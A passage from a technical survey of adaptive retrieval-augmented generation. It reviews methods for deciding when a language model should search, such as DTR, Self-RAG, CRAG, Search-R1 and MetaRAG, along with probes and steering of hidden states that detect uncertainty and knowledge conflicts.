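| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 60.8 | 57.6 | 62.2 | 33.8% |
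| Qwen2.5 7B | PopQA | 20.0 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NQ-Open | 38.8 | 37.4 | 39.6 | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 80.8 | 67.6 | 83.8 | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA | 35.2 | 24.8 | 36.6 | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ-Open | 53.8 | 48.6 | 57.6 | 0.8% |

Always retrieving did worse than never retrieving in all six rows, so a gate could beat always retrieving just by rarely searching. With Llama on TriviaQA, the margin gate scored 16.2 points more than always retrieving, but never retrieving would have gained 13.2 of those points.

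Retrieval can't explain the other 3 points either. If a gate searches on 0.1% of questions and otherwise answers exactly as the model would without retrieval, its score can't differ from the never-retrieve score by more than 0.1 points. On NQ-Open the limit is 0.8 points, but the gate gained 3.8. Something other than retrieval must have differed between the runs, so the smaller gains in the table are also hard to attribute to the gate.

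### A trigger where retrieval helps

In *Decide Then Retrieve*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with the same Qwen2.5 7B model on TriviaQA. Always retrieving raised the score from 43.2% to 56.3%. On Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, it raised the score from 17.4% to 34.3%. They searched a Wikipedia collection of 21 million documents, while Wang and colleagues indexed only a subset of Wikipedia. The very different scores without retrieval suggest that the prompts or the scoring also differed.

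Their system, DTR, first has the model write a complete answer from memory. Its uncertainty is

u = −(1/T) · log P(answer | question)

where T is the number of tokens, so exp(−u) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. DTR searches when u exceeds a threshold. The thresholds that Chen and colleagues tested, from 0.001 to 0.01, correspond to mean probabilities of 99.9% to 99.0%, so the model has to be almost certain to avoid a search.

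Chen and colleagues start from the rule of retrieving when r > p, with no penalty for searching. They split r into the chance of finding the right passages and the chance of answering correctly from them, but DTR's trigger still estimates only p. Even so, in their tests retrieval lowered accuracy when u was low and helped more as u rose, as it must for a confidence threshold to work.

With the 7B model, DTR searched on 84–92% of questions on average, far more often than TARG. The trigger added almost nothing to accuracy, since removing it lowered the average score over five datasets only from 37.87% to 37.84%. Most of the improvement over ordinary retrieval, which scored 35.81%, came from a second component, which searches once with the question and once with a passage the model writes, then keeps the documents that match both. Without this component, the score fell to 35.98%.

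The trigger was more useful with the 72B model, which stores more facts. On TriviaQA, it scored 62.5% without retrieval and 64.3% with ordinary retrieval. Using the double search on every question raised the score to 64.6%. With the trigger set at u = 0.01, DTR searched on 54% of the questions and scored 67.2%.

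## Training a model to request documents and criticise its answers: Self-RAG

FLARE and its successors use token probabilities to decide when to retrieve. Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *SELF-RAG*, instead trained a model to output this decision using special tokens added to its vocabulary. The model uses these tokens to request documents and to grade both the documents and its own answers. The probability of such a token can serve as a confidence signal, but what it measures depends on how the model learned to use the token.

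There are four kinds of these *reflection tokens*.

| Token | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether documents would help with the next sentence | yes, no, continue |
| Relevance | Whether a passage has useful information for the request | relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | Whether the passage backs up the sentence | fully, partially, not at all |
| Usefulness | Whether the reply is a helpful answer | 5 (best) to 1 |

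"Continue" means that the model goes on using a passage it already has.

### Where the labels come from

Training took four steps:

1. Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 assign reflection tokens to sample instructions and answers, and collected roughly 4,000 to 20,000 labels of each kind. They checked 20 of each by hand and agreed with 95% of the retrieve and relevance labels, 90% of the support labels and 80% of the usefulness labels.
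2. They trained a critic, based on Llama 2 7B, to reproduce GPT-4's labels. It matched them 93.8% of the time for retrieve, 93.5% for support, 80.2% for relevance and 73.5% for usefulness.
3. The critic inserted reflection tokens into about 146,000 existing instruction-answer pairs. Where it called for retrieval, a retriever fetched passages, and the critic graded them.
4. They trained the generator, Llama 2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters, to predict the next token of this annotated text. The training loss skipped the passages, so the generator learned to write answers and reflection tokens but not documents. It no longer needed the critic afterwards.

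The retrieve labels don't depend on what Llama 2 knows. GPT-4 was instructed to judge whether web documents would help produce a better response, so it would probably give the same label to a question about who directed a famous film and one about who directed an obscure film. The token can separate a factual question from a request for a poem, but it doesn't estimate p, the chance that this particular model answers correctly from memory.

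The choice of training passages also gave the generator little opportunity to learn that a relevant passage can be wrong. The retriever's query included the existing answer, and training examples used a relevant passage that at least partially supported that answer. They included an unsupportive passage only if the retriever found nothing better.

### Scoring candidate sentences

Self-RAG works through an answer in segments, which are sentences in these experiments. Before each one, it retrieves if

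P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) > δ

where the probabilities are those of the retrieve token's values. Asai and colleagues set the threshold δ to 0.2 for most tasks to encourage retrieval. At that setting, the system searches even when "no" is almost four times as probable as "yes".

After a search, the model processes the passages in parallel and writes one candidate sentence from each. The score of a candidate y_t, written from passage d in reply to request x, is

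f = P(y_t | x, d, y_<t) + w_rel · s_rel + w_sup · s_sup + w_use · s_use

The three critique scores come from the probabilities of the reflection tokens:

s_rel = P(relevant) / (P(relevant) + P(irrelevant))

s_sup = (P(fully) + 0.5 · P(partially)) / (P(fully) + P(partially) + P(not at all))

s_use = Σ v_i · P(i) / Σ P(i)

Here i runs over the usefulness grades, and v_i is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 for grades 1 to 5. The default weights are 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. The system keeps the two best partial answers after each sentence and returns the best complete answer.

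Suppose the question is again how much it costs to post a letter, and the retriever finds two pages. The first is a news story about a rise to 82 cents that the regulator later turned down. From this page, the model writes "Posting a letter costs 82 cents." The second is the current price list, from which the model writes "Posting a letter costs 78 cents, and delivery takes two days." The list doesn't mention delivery times. All the probabilities below are invented.

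| | 82 cents | 78 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Relevant | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Fully / partially / not supported | 0.85 / 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.60 / 0.10 |
| Usefulness 5 / 4 / 3 | 0.6 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 |

For the first candidate, s_sup is 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90 and s_use is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. For the second, they are 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 and 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.80. The totals are

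f(82 cents) = 0.40 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 2.575

f(78 cents) = 0.45 + 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 2.400

Self-RAG would choose the wrong price because the sentence that states it is better supported by its page. It would choose the right price only if the weight on support were below about 0.42, and raising the weight increases the wrong answer's score relative to the right one's.

### Results on Llama 2

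The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, which is now obsolete. The most informative baseline is the "same data" column, for which Asai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same instruction-answer pairs as Self-RAG, but without passages or reflection tokens, and gave it retrieved passages at test time. The PopQA results cover 1,399 questions about subjects whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month. PubHealth consists of health claims to be judged true or false, and ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions.

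| Task | No retrieval | Retrieval | Same data, retrieval | Self-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 14.7 | 38.2 | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| TriviaQA | 30.5 | 42.5 | 57.3 | 66.4 |
| PubHealth | 34.2 | 30.0 | 64.3 | 72.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 21.8 | 48.0 | 65.8 | 67.3 |
| Biographies (factual precision) | 44.5 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 81.2 |
| ASQA (correctness) | 7.9 | 15.2 | 31.0 | 30.0 |
| ASQA (citation precision) | – | 2.9 | 5.0 | 66.9 |

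Much of the improvement over plain Llama 2 comes from the training data. Compared with the model trained on the same data, Self-RAG scores 1.5 to 9.1 points higher on the first five tasks and one point lower on ASQA correctness. Its largest gain by far is in citation precision, which, like the support token, measures whether the cited passages support the text.

For the ablations, Asai and colleagues used a smaller training set of 50,000 examples. Models trained without passages did much worse, and so did models trained without the critic, where every example had the top passage and no reflection tokens. But removing the critic also removes the retrieve decision, the choice among passages and the self-grading, so this result can't show which of them matters. Asai and colleagues also tested narrower changes after training. Using only the retriever's top passage caused a large drop on PopQA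 and ASQA, and removing the support score hurt ASQA. Choosing among several passages therefore seems to account for a good part of the gain.

Raising δ made the system search less often, which lowered accuracy slightly on PubHealth and more on PopQA. The larger drop on PopQA is expected, because plain Llama 2 answers only 14.7% of these PopQA questions from memory, so skipping almost any search is risky.

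Self-RAG was still in use as a baseline in 2026, when Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff tested it on MALT, a dataset of rare facts, in *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*. It got 54.2% exactly right, compared with 13.6% for Llama 2 7B without documents. Their own pipeline searches with several paraphrases of each relation and requires no fine-tuning. It scored 58.6% with Llama 2 7B writing the answers, although GPT-4o-mini summarised the passages first.

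### Supported by the passage, true or not

The support token measures how well a sentence agrees with a passage. If the passage is false, a sentence that repeats it still counts as fully supported, as with the 82-cent stamp. The other tokens don't correct for this, because a false passage can be relevant, and Asai and colleagues define usefulness "independently from whether it is in fact factual or not".

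The token also uses one value, "no support", both for sentences whose claims are missing from the passage and for sentences that the passage contradicts. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote that a man had been chief executive since 2010, although according to the passage he had stepped down in 2015. The low grade was useful there, but because any conflict with the passage counts against the sentence, the model would have received the same grade if its sentence had been right and the passage wrong.

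Once Self-RAG retrieves, it generates every candidate answer from a passage, so it never compares them with the closed-book answer. Asai and colleagues measured how often correct answers to PopQA and TriviaQA questions were missing from the retrieved passages. The figure was 2% for Self-RAG and 15–20% for the instruction-tuned models they examined. That is good for citations, but it also means that Self-RAG rarely answers correctly from memory when the passages lack the answer.

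### Grading documents separately: Corrective RAG

A separate grader would at least not depend on the generator's own judgement. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built one from T5-large, a model with 0.77 billion parameters. Their system, CRAG, scores each retrieved document from −1 to 1 and takes one of three actions:

- **Correct:** at least one document scores above an upper threshold. CRAG splits the documents into short strips, drops the irrelevant ones and passes on the rest.
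- **Incorrect:** every document scores below a lower threshold. CRAG discards them all and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous:** anything in between. CRAG combines the filtered documents with web results.

On PopQA, with Self-RAG's fine-tuned Llama 2 7B as the generator, ordinary retrieval scored 52.8%, Self-RAG 54.9%, CRAG 59.8%, and CRAG combined with Self-RAG 61.8%. Removing any one of CRAG's three actions lowered its score by at most 1.5 points, whereas passing on whole documents instead of filtered strips lowered it by 5.6. Adding web results to ordinary retrieval raised its score only to 53.8%.

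CRAG filters out irrelevant documents, such as a mathematician's page retrieved for a singer of the same name, but not relevant documents that are false. Yan and colleagues trained the evaluator on relevance, using passages from the subject's own Wikipedia page as positive examples and other search results as negative ones. This training doesn't penalise a page about the right subject that gives the wrong date. CRAG accounts for the reliability of sources only through a fixed preference for pages such as Wikipedia in its web search. When it rejects its documents, it looks for more documents, so it doesn't consider the model's memory as an alternative either.

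The evaluator may not even measure relevance. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, examined which words drove the evaluator's scores in nine examples and found that it mostly matched names. It gave a low score to a factually correct document for "Who directed Titanic?", perhaps because film titles were rare in its training data. Nine examples are weak evidence, but the paper's results on 1,385 PopQA questions also show that a high grade doesn't guarantee a correct answer. "Correct" was the most common action for the 40 questions about religion, yet the system answered only 5% of them correctly. The retrieved pages were probably about the right person but didn't mention their religion.

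In his version of CRAG, the generator, Phi-3-mini, answered from memory when the evaluator rejected every document. It was right on 73% of such questions about countries and on none about authors, composers or directors. A bad grade for the documents lowers r but gives no information about p.

### Learning to search from right and wrong answers

Self-RAG learns to imitate labels that GPT-4 produced. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such labels, because the model tries different outputs and training makes the ones that led to a reward more likely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this to search. The model is prompted to reason first, search if it lacks knowledge and answer when it needs nothing more. It can write a query between two markers at any point, and the system then inserts the results. This repeats until the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of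 actions. As in Self-RAG, the training loss excludes the retrieved text.

The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. It has an advantage over Self-RAG's labels because it depends on what this particular model can do. Answering at once earns an average reward of p and searching first earns r, so training should favour a search whenever r > p. But the reward includes no penalty for searching (c = 0) and no term for confidence. A needless search lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which decision caused the error.

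Search-R1 achieved relative improvements over ordinary retrieval baselines of 41% with Qwen2.5 7B and 20% with the 3B version. *ReSearch* (2025) introduced a similar method in the same month, which also trained the model without worked examples of reasoning to imitate.

### Needless and omitted searches

In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often two such agents, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, search when they don't need to (over-search) or fail to search when they should (under-search). For over-search, they took every step with a search and had the model answer the query from memory and the preceding text instead. Search-R1 got 27.7% of these right and R1-Searcher 20.2%. For under-search, they measured the error rate in steps without a search, which was 34% for Search-R1 and 63% for R1-Searcher.

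These figures may make the decisions look worse than they are. Suppose a model has p = 0.3 and r = 0.7 at every step where it searches. Each search is a good decision, but 30% of them will count as needless in hindsight. Similarly, an error in a step without a search may come from bad reasoning, or from lacking a fact that no search would have found.

Judging by the same numbers, the agents' decisions about when to search even seem to carry some information. Search-R1 was right on 66% of the steps where it didn't search, but could have answered only 28% of the other steps without searching. For R1-Searcher, the figures are 37% and 20%. The comparison is rough, because steps without a search include simple inferences from text the agent has already retrieved.

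Training a model to avoid needless searches (over-search) tends to make it omit necessary ones (under-search), and vice versa. *HiPRAG* (2025) rewards individual search decisions as well as the final answer. When its reward for a 3B model targeted only over-search, over-search fell to 4.9%, but under-search was 52.7%. When it targeted only under-search, over-search was 6.6% and under-search was 16.9%. Targeting under-search was the better choice for this model, because it greatly reduced under-search with only slightly more over-search.

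All these agents have 7 billion parameters or fewer, but a larger model doesn't remove the problem. *NoteVQA* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B on 252 questions about images from online communities, with and without search tools. Searching corrected 33 wrong answers (13% of the questions) and introduced 28 new errors (11%), though some of these changes may be chance differences between the two runs. The main difficulty was finding useful evidence, which only about two of the 1,623 web searches (0.12%) returned.

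### Do the decisions follow the model's confidence?

Wu and colleagues generated five responses per question and grouped them by the lowest token probability in their search queries. The group with higher probabilities was more accurate in 10 of 16 comparisons and tied in the other six. They then trained a 3B model, rewarding it only when its answer was correct and, if it searched, every token of the query had a probability of at least 0.4. Average accuracy rose from 30.9% to 34.4%. Under-search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, while over-search fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%.

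But the probability of a query measures confidence in how to word the search, not in the closed-book answer. A query can have a high probability because the model is confident that it lacks the fact. The experiment shows that high-probability queries are associated with correct answers, which is a weaker result than showing that the model searches when p is low.

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, compared the decision with a more direct measure. At each step during training, they separately asked the model whether it could answer the question confidently, and computed

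b = P(Yes) − P(No)

If b is positive, the model should answer, and if b is negative, it should search. The reward for a trajectory (the full run of searches and the answer) is

R = correct · (1 + 0.1 · share of steps that agree with b)

where "correct" is 1 or 0. Multiplying by it matters, because otherwise a model can collect the bonus by becoming confident and answering at once. When Qi and colleagues also rewarded agreement on wrong answers, the average number of searches fell from 1.60 to 1.12 and accuracy fell from 41.7% to 39.6%.

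On seven question sets, MetaRAG with Qwen2.5 7B scored 45.4% with 1.74 searches per question, compared with 39.6% and 2.61 for Search-R1. The agreement bonus by itself did not improve accuracy. Adding it to the 3B version changed the score from 41.9% to 41.7% and reduced searches per question from 2.14 to 1.60. Acting on stated confidence therefore saved a quarter of the searches with almost no loss of accuracy. This gain is worthwhile, but it is different from identifying which questions need a search.

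Qi and colleagues also tested whether training had changed the confidence signal. They used perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities, to separate questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. The untrained 7B model had an AUROC of 0.595, where 0.5 is chance. Search-R1, HiPRAG and a third search agent, GiGPO, all scored lower, so learning to search seems to have made the signal slightly worse. MetaRAG scored 0.602, barely better than the untrained model.

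## Reading uncertainty and conflict from internal activations

The perplexity signal that Qi and colleagues tested comes from token probabilities, which a model computes last. Before that, a model such as Llama 3 8B computes 4,096 numbers for each token at each of its 32 layers, and these activations might hold information that is lost in the probabilities. Researchers have used them to decide when to retrieve and to detect when a retrieved document contradicts the model's memory.

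The numbers for one token at one layer are its *hidden state*. Each layer computes a change and adds it to the hidden state, and researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. The change comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and from a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A linear probe turns a hidden state h into a probability:

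P(label = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A probe can use anything in h that correlates with the label in its training examples, so its accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what the label was and how else the examples differed.

### Scattered hidden states: SeaKR

*SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty from the model's internal states and retrieves when it is high. The system samples several answers to the same question and compares their hidden states instead of their wording. Hidden states that point in widely different directions suggest that the answers disagree and the model is uncertain.

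SeaKR measures the scatter with the determinant of a Gram matrix, which lists the dot product of every pair of vectors. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the matrix has 1s on its diagonal and cos θ in the other two cells, so

det G = 1 × 1 − cos θ × cos θ = 1 − cos² θ

The determinant is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 0.03 if they are 10° apart, 0.75 at 60° and 1 at a right angle.

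With more vectors, the determinant is the squared volume of the shape they span. If two vectors are identical, the shape is flat and the determinant is 0, however much the others differ. Three samples therefore give 0 whether all three agree or two agree and the third is at a right angle to them. Adding a small number to the diagonal distinguishes these cases. With 0.1 added, the determinant is 0.031 when all three agree, 0.231 when two agree and the third is at a right angle, and 1.331 when all three are at right angles to each other.

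This signal needs no labels because it measures agreement between samples, not correctness. It therefore shares a weakness with counting identical answers. When a model gives the same false answer every time, its samples show no scatter, so SeaKR doesn't search.

SeaKR also uses uncertainty to choose among reasoning strategies and among retrieved snippets. It keeps the snippet that lowers the model's uncertainty the most, which is risky when a false snippet is the most convincing one. Suppose the search for the price of posting a letter returns both the official price list, which is a large table of weights and sizes, and the news story about the rejected rise to 82 cents. When the model is given the table, it sometimes reads the wrong row, so its answers vary. It always answers 82 cents when given the story, so SeaKR would keep the story.

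Jeripity Venkata's tests with false sentences showed that models are misled easily enough for this to matter. The rule may also favour a page that repeats something the model only partly learned in training, because a page that contradicts it could lead the model to give conflicting answers.

### A direction for confidence: CtrlA

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CTRLA*, look for a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to confidence. They find it in four steps:

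1. GPT-4 writes a set of confident and unconfident statements.
2. The model reads each statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be a confident person and once after an instruction to pretend to be an unconfident one.
3. At each layer, Liu and colleagues subtract the second set of hidden states from the first, token by token.
4. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these differences vary most. This is the layer's confidence direction.

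While the model writes an answer, CtrlA takes the dot product of each token's hidden state with the confidence direction. It averages the result over the layers, rescales it using the scores of earlier tokens, and subtracts a threshold τ. As in FLARE, a single token can trigger a search, here by having a negative score, unless it is a function word or has already appeared. Raising τ made the system search more often, and accuracy rose and then fell.

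This direction comes from contrasting two personas, neither of which depends on whether the model knows the fact, so it may partly capture an assertive tone. If so, a user's request for cautious wording could trigger more searches without changing what the model knows, and a false statement in a firm tone could go unnoticed.

A model can be confident when it writes that it doesn't know the answer, in which case the monitor doesn't trigger a search. To catch these cases, the published version of *CTRLA* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate check for typical phrases of refusal. The direction also depends on which statements are used to find it if there are few of them, although Liu and colleagues found that 512 were enough to make it fairly stable.

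The researchers tested the direction on 50 answerable questions they had written and 50 unanswerable ones from an existing dataset. The monitor correctly classified 47 of the answerable questions and 42 of the unanswerable ones. But retrieval can only help when the model is missing a fact, and recognising that is different from recognising an unanswerable question.

With Llama 2 7B Chat, CtrlA answered 34.3% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions exactly right, compared with 30.2% for SeaKR and 22.0% for DRAGIN. It is unclear how much of this lead comes from the retrieval trigger, because CtrlA also writes its own search queries and adds an "honesty" direction to the hidden states. With Mistral 7B on PopQA, the honesty direction alone raised accuracy from 58.5% to 61.8%.

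### Detecting a conflict before the answer

If a probe could detect a knowledge conflict from activations, the system would not need to generate a closed-book answer to compare with the document. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained such probes on Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*.

They paired each question with one passage that supports the closed-book answer and one that contradicts it. The probe read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. Its label, *conflict present*, indicated whether the passage contradicted the closed-book answer.

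On Llama 3 8B, the probe's accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90% at layer 14, and declined slightly until the last layer. These results come from NQSwap, a dataset that replaces the answer in a real passage with another name. Llama 2 7B showed a similar rise and fall on NQSwap and on two other datasets, Macnoise and ConflictQA.

A second probe, applied only to conflicts, predicted the *source used*, that is, whether the model would give the context answer or the closed-book answer. Its accuracy peaked at layer 16 or 17, slightly later than the conflict probe's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model detects the conflict first and then chooses a source. The order of the peaks is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it, since a probe can read information at a layer where the model doesn't use it.

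The hidden states were also more skewed when the model followed the passage, with a few very large values among many small ones. In Llama 3 8B, this difference appeared between layers 20 and 30.

### What else could the conflict probe be detecting?

The questions alone can't explain the 90%. Each one appears with both kinds of passage, so its wording doesn't reveal the label, and none appears in both the training and test sets.

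The passages are a more likely source of cues. Replacing a name can leave a passage slightly incoherent, for example if it credits *Titanic* to Steven Spielberg but goes on to describe James Cameron's career. A probe could learn to detect this mismatch, which would be there even if the model had never heard of the film.

Chance accuracy in the early layers doesn't rule this out. The last token of the prompt is usually the same for every question, and attention needs several layers to bring in information from the passage. A better control would be to make the same replacements in passages about facts the model doesn't know. If the probe still detected a conflict, it would be responding to the edit and not to a contradiction with memory. Zhao and colleagues report no control of this kind.

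They also don't report training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another. The similar curves on three datasets show that the information becomes readable at similar depths, but not that the same weights w would work on all three, let alone on a company's own documents, where conflicts come from old versions and misprints instead of swapped names.

### Steering the model toward one source: SpARE

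In a companion study, the same group tried to control which source the model uses. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) introduced SpARE, which edits hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 131,072.

SpARE first collects hidden states from cases where the passage conflicts with the model's memory, and labels each one by the source the model used. It then picks the features whose values depend most strongly on that label. Some are higher when the model follows the passage, and others when it follows its memory.

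To steer toward memory, SpARE reduces the context features and raises the memory features. Let z be a feature's current value, and let z_C and z_M be its averages in the cases where the model used context and memory. The edits are

remove min(z, z_C) from each context feature

add max(z_M − z, 0) to each memory feature

When steering toward memory, if a context feature is at 3 and z_C is 2, SpARE subtracts 2 from the feature. If a memory feature is at 0.5 and z_M is 2, SpARE adds 1.5. The autoencoder converts these edits into a change to the hidden state, and SpARE multiplies that change by a strength α, set to 2 for Llama 3 8B. To steer toward context, SpARE subtracts from memory features and adds to context features.

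The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer, with and without steering, when the passage contradicted its memory.

| Dataset and model | Memory answer, unsteered | Steered to memory | Context answer, unsteered | Steered to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQSwap, Llama 3 8B | 26.6% | 47.5% | 42.7% | 77.7% |
| NQSwap, Llama 2 7B | 22.2% | 43.8% | 41.7% | 69.3% |
| NQSwap, Gemma 2 9B | 26.3% | 44.1% | 46.0% | 73.8% |
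| Macnoise, Llama 3 8B | 19.0% | 30.7% | 69.4% | 92.2% |
| Macnoise, Llama 2 7B | 22.4% | 35.4% | 62.4% | 87.3% |
| Macnoise, Gemma 2 9B | 17.1% | 35.5% | 59.3% | 88.0% |

SpARE shifted every model in both directions, but no steered model gave the memory answer more than half the time. The edit had to both remove and add features. Removing features without adding any gave no correct answers, and adding features without removing any did worse than no steering. Editing worked best in the middle layers, where the conflict probe was also most accurate.

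This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because changing the features changed the answer. When Zhao and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B toward memory, the conflict probe immediately became worse at detecting conflicts, although the prompt still contained the contradicting passage. Steering toward context made conflicts easier to detect. The probe's score therefore depends partly on which source the model is about to use, and it may miss conflicts when the model is about to ignore the passage.

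### Switching off entropy neurons

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether a few "entropy neurons" suppress copying from the context. These neurons change how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens but hardly affect how those tokens rank. The researchers chose a few from the last layer of each of five models, such as 12 of the 8,192 in Phi-1.5.

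The prompts stated a falsehood and then repeated the start of the sentence, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could continue with the answer from the context (Italy), the answer from its memory (France) or something else. Tighidet and colleagues then fixed the entropy neurons at their average values, which removes their influence, and counted how many answers switched between these three categories. Although this is an intervention rather than a probe, it also measures which source the model used.

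Only 0.1% to 1.0% of answers changed category. Most of the 100 random sets of neurons used as a control changed fewer, so the effect is probably real in at least some models. The table shows where the new context answers came from, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

| Model | Memory answers that became context answers | Other answers that became context answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
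| Pythia 1.4B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |
| Mistral 7B | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |

In the first four models, removing the neurons' influence mainly turned answers that matched neither source into copies of the context. In three of them, it switched fewer answers from memory to context than removing the influence of the random sets did. Only the Mistral 7B results clearly fit the idea that entropy neurons help a model keep its answer from memory instead of copying the context.

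The size of the effect also depends on the replacement value. In Llama 3 8B, the median changed 0.1% of answers and an extremely high value changed 99.5%, though the high value may simply have disrupted the model.

### Conflicts among images, text and memory

Probing once before the answer is less useful for a model that reasons at length, since a conflict can arise at any step. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a probe that checks every token as the model writes it. They collected more than 7,500 chains of reasoning from three models that work with images and text.

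The examples contain conflicts between image and memory, image and text, or text and memory. Another language model marked the parts of each chain that relied on incompatible facts. The probe's label for each token is therefore one of these three types of conflict or "no conflict".

When Tang and colleagues took the highest token score within each marked part of the reasoning, a linear probe detected conflict with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99. A system monitoring live output doesn't have these marked parts, so it has to judge each token separately. On individual tokens, the probe missed 46.6% of those in conflict and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. Only 4–7% of the reasoning tokens were in conflict. In 1,000 tokens with 50 in conflict, the probe would catch about 27 and wrongly flag about 107, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

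The probe was better at telling the types apart once it had detected a conflict. It correctly identified 99.4% of the text–memory tokens, 94.8% of the image–text tokens and 80.7% of the image–memory tokens. But Tang and colleagues built a separate set of examples for each type, and the sets differ in other ways. For example, one model wrote an average of 1,769 tokens for image–text conflicts and 239 for text–memory conflicts. The probe may therefore have partly learned to recognise the kind of task.

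The signal was strongest in layers 15 to 22 of the two 7-billion-parameter models and, as in the text-only studies, faded in their final layers. It remained strong as deep as layer 39 of the third model, which has 11 billion parameters.

Tang and colleagues also used the probe to steer generation away from conflict, which reduced obvious errors by about 30%. Steering toward the source that the benchmark treats as reliable worked much better than steering toward the other one. That source is set in advance, without using the probe. It is the image in the two sets with image conflicts and memory in the text–memory set. If the postage for a letter has gone up since training, steering toward memory would give the old price.

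### Missing knowledge and conflicting knowledge

A model can also be uncertain because its training text contained conflicting answers. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes separating this case from missing knowledge. Its example of missing knowledge is the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, an obscure football club that the training text may barely mention. Its example of conflicting answers is the head coach of Chelsea, for whom the text may give four names, all correct at some time.

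They propose two probes, both of which would read the hidden states from a single pass through the model. One would detect missing knowledge, and its training label is the number of times the fact occurs in the training text. The other would detect conflict, and its label is the entropy of the counts of the fact's different versions. For example, the entropy is 0 if the text names one coach 100 times, and about 1.85 bits if it names four coaches 40, 30, 20 and 10 times. The system would search if the fact is rare and reason for longer if the versions conflict.

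A single uncertainty score can't support this choice, just as it can't tell missing knowledge from an ambiguous request. Experiments in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) suggest that combining the usual scores doesn't separate missing knowledge from ambiguity either, but that a dedicated ambiguity classifier adds useful information.

The proposal to handle conflict with more reasoning is less convincing. More reasoning may help a model pick the latest of four coaches, but if the club has appointed a fifth since the training text ended, the model can find the name only by searching. Facts with several versions often change, so many of them should probably trigger a search too.

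The probes are still untested. In preliminary experiments with Llama 2 7B, Dey and colleagues instead triggered retrieval with two existing uncertainty scores. The better one, semantic entropy, improved results by 5.9% over never retrieving and 3.3% over always retrieving. These results support selective retrieval, but not the claim that activations can separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Why a conflict detector can't choose a source

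Dey and colleagues study conflict within the model's memory. When memory conflicts with a document, even a perfect conflict detector would leave the problem of deciding which one to trust. In these four invented cases, posting a letter currently costs 78 cents.

| Closed-book answer | Context answer | Conflict? | Right source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 78 | yes | context |
| 78 | 82 | yes | memory |
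| 73 | 82 | yes | neither |
| 73 | 73 | no | neither |

The detector gives the same output in the first three rows, although each calls for a different action, because its label records only whether the answers differ, not which one is right. The *source used* label doesn't help either, because the source the model tends to use may not be the one it should use. None of the probes described here had *answer correct* as its label.

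The datasets can hide this limitation. In NQSwap, the contradicting passages are false by construction, so a system that relied on the model's memory whenever it detected a conflict would score very well. If the same system were used with an index of postal prices in which the page is right in 80% of conflicts, it would choose the wrong source in at least 80% of them, even with a perfect detector. Training a probe on *answer correct* wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since a probe trained on NQSwap could learn that contradicting passages are false.

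A detector can still show when a choice is necessary. Zhao and colleagues suggest alerting the user and letting them decide, and a system could also search for another document. Neither would happen in the last row of the table, because the page is as out of date as the model's memory and the detector detects no conflict.

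## Testing 35 ways of deciding when to retrieve

Most of the triggers described so far were tested by their own developers, who chose the model, prompts and document collection, so the scores are hard to compare. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran 35 methods on the same questions with one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and one retriever, BM25 over Wikipedia.

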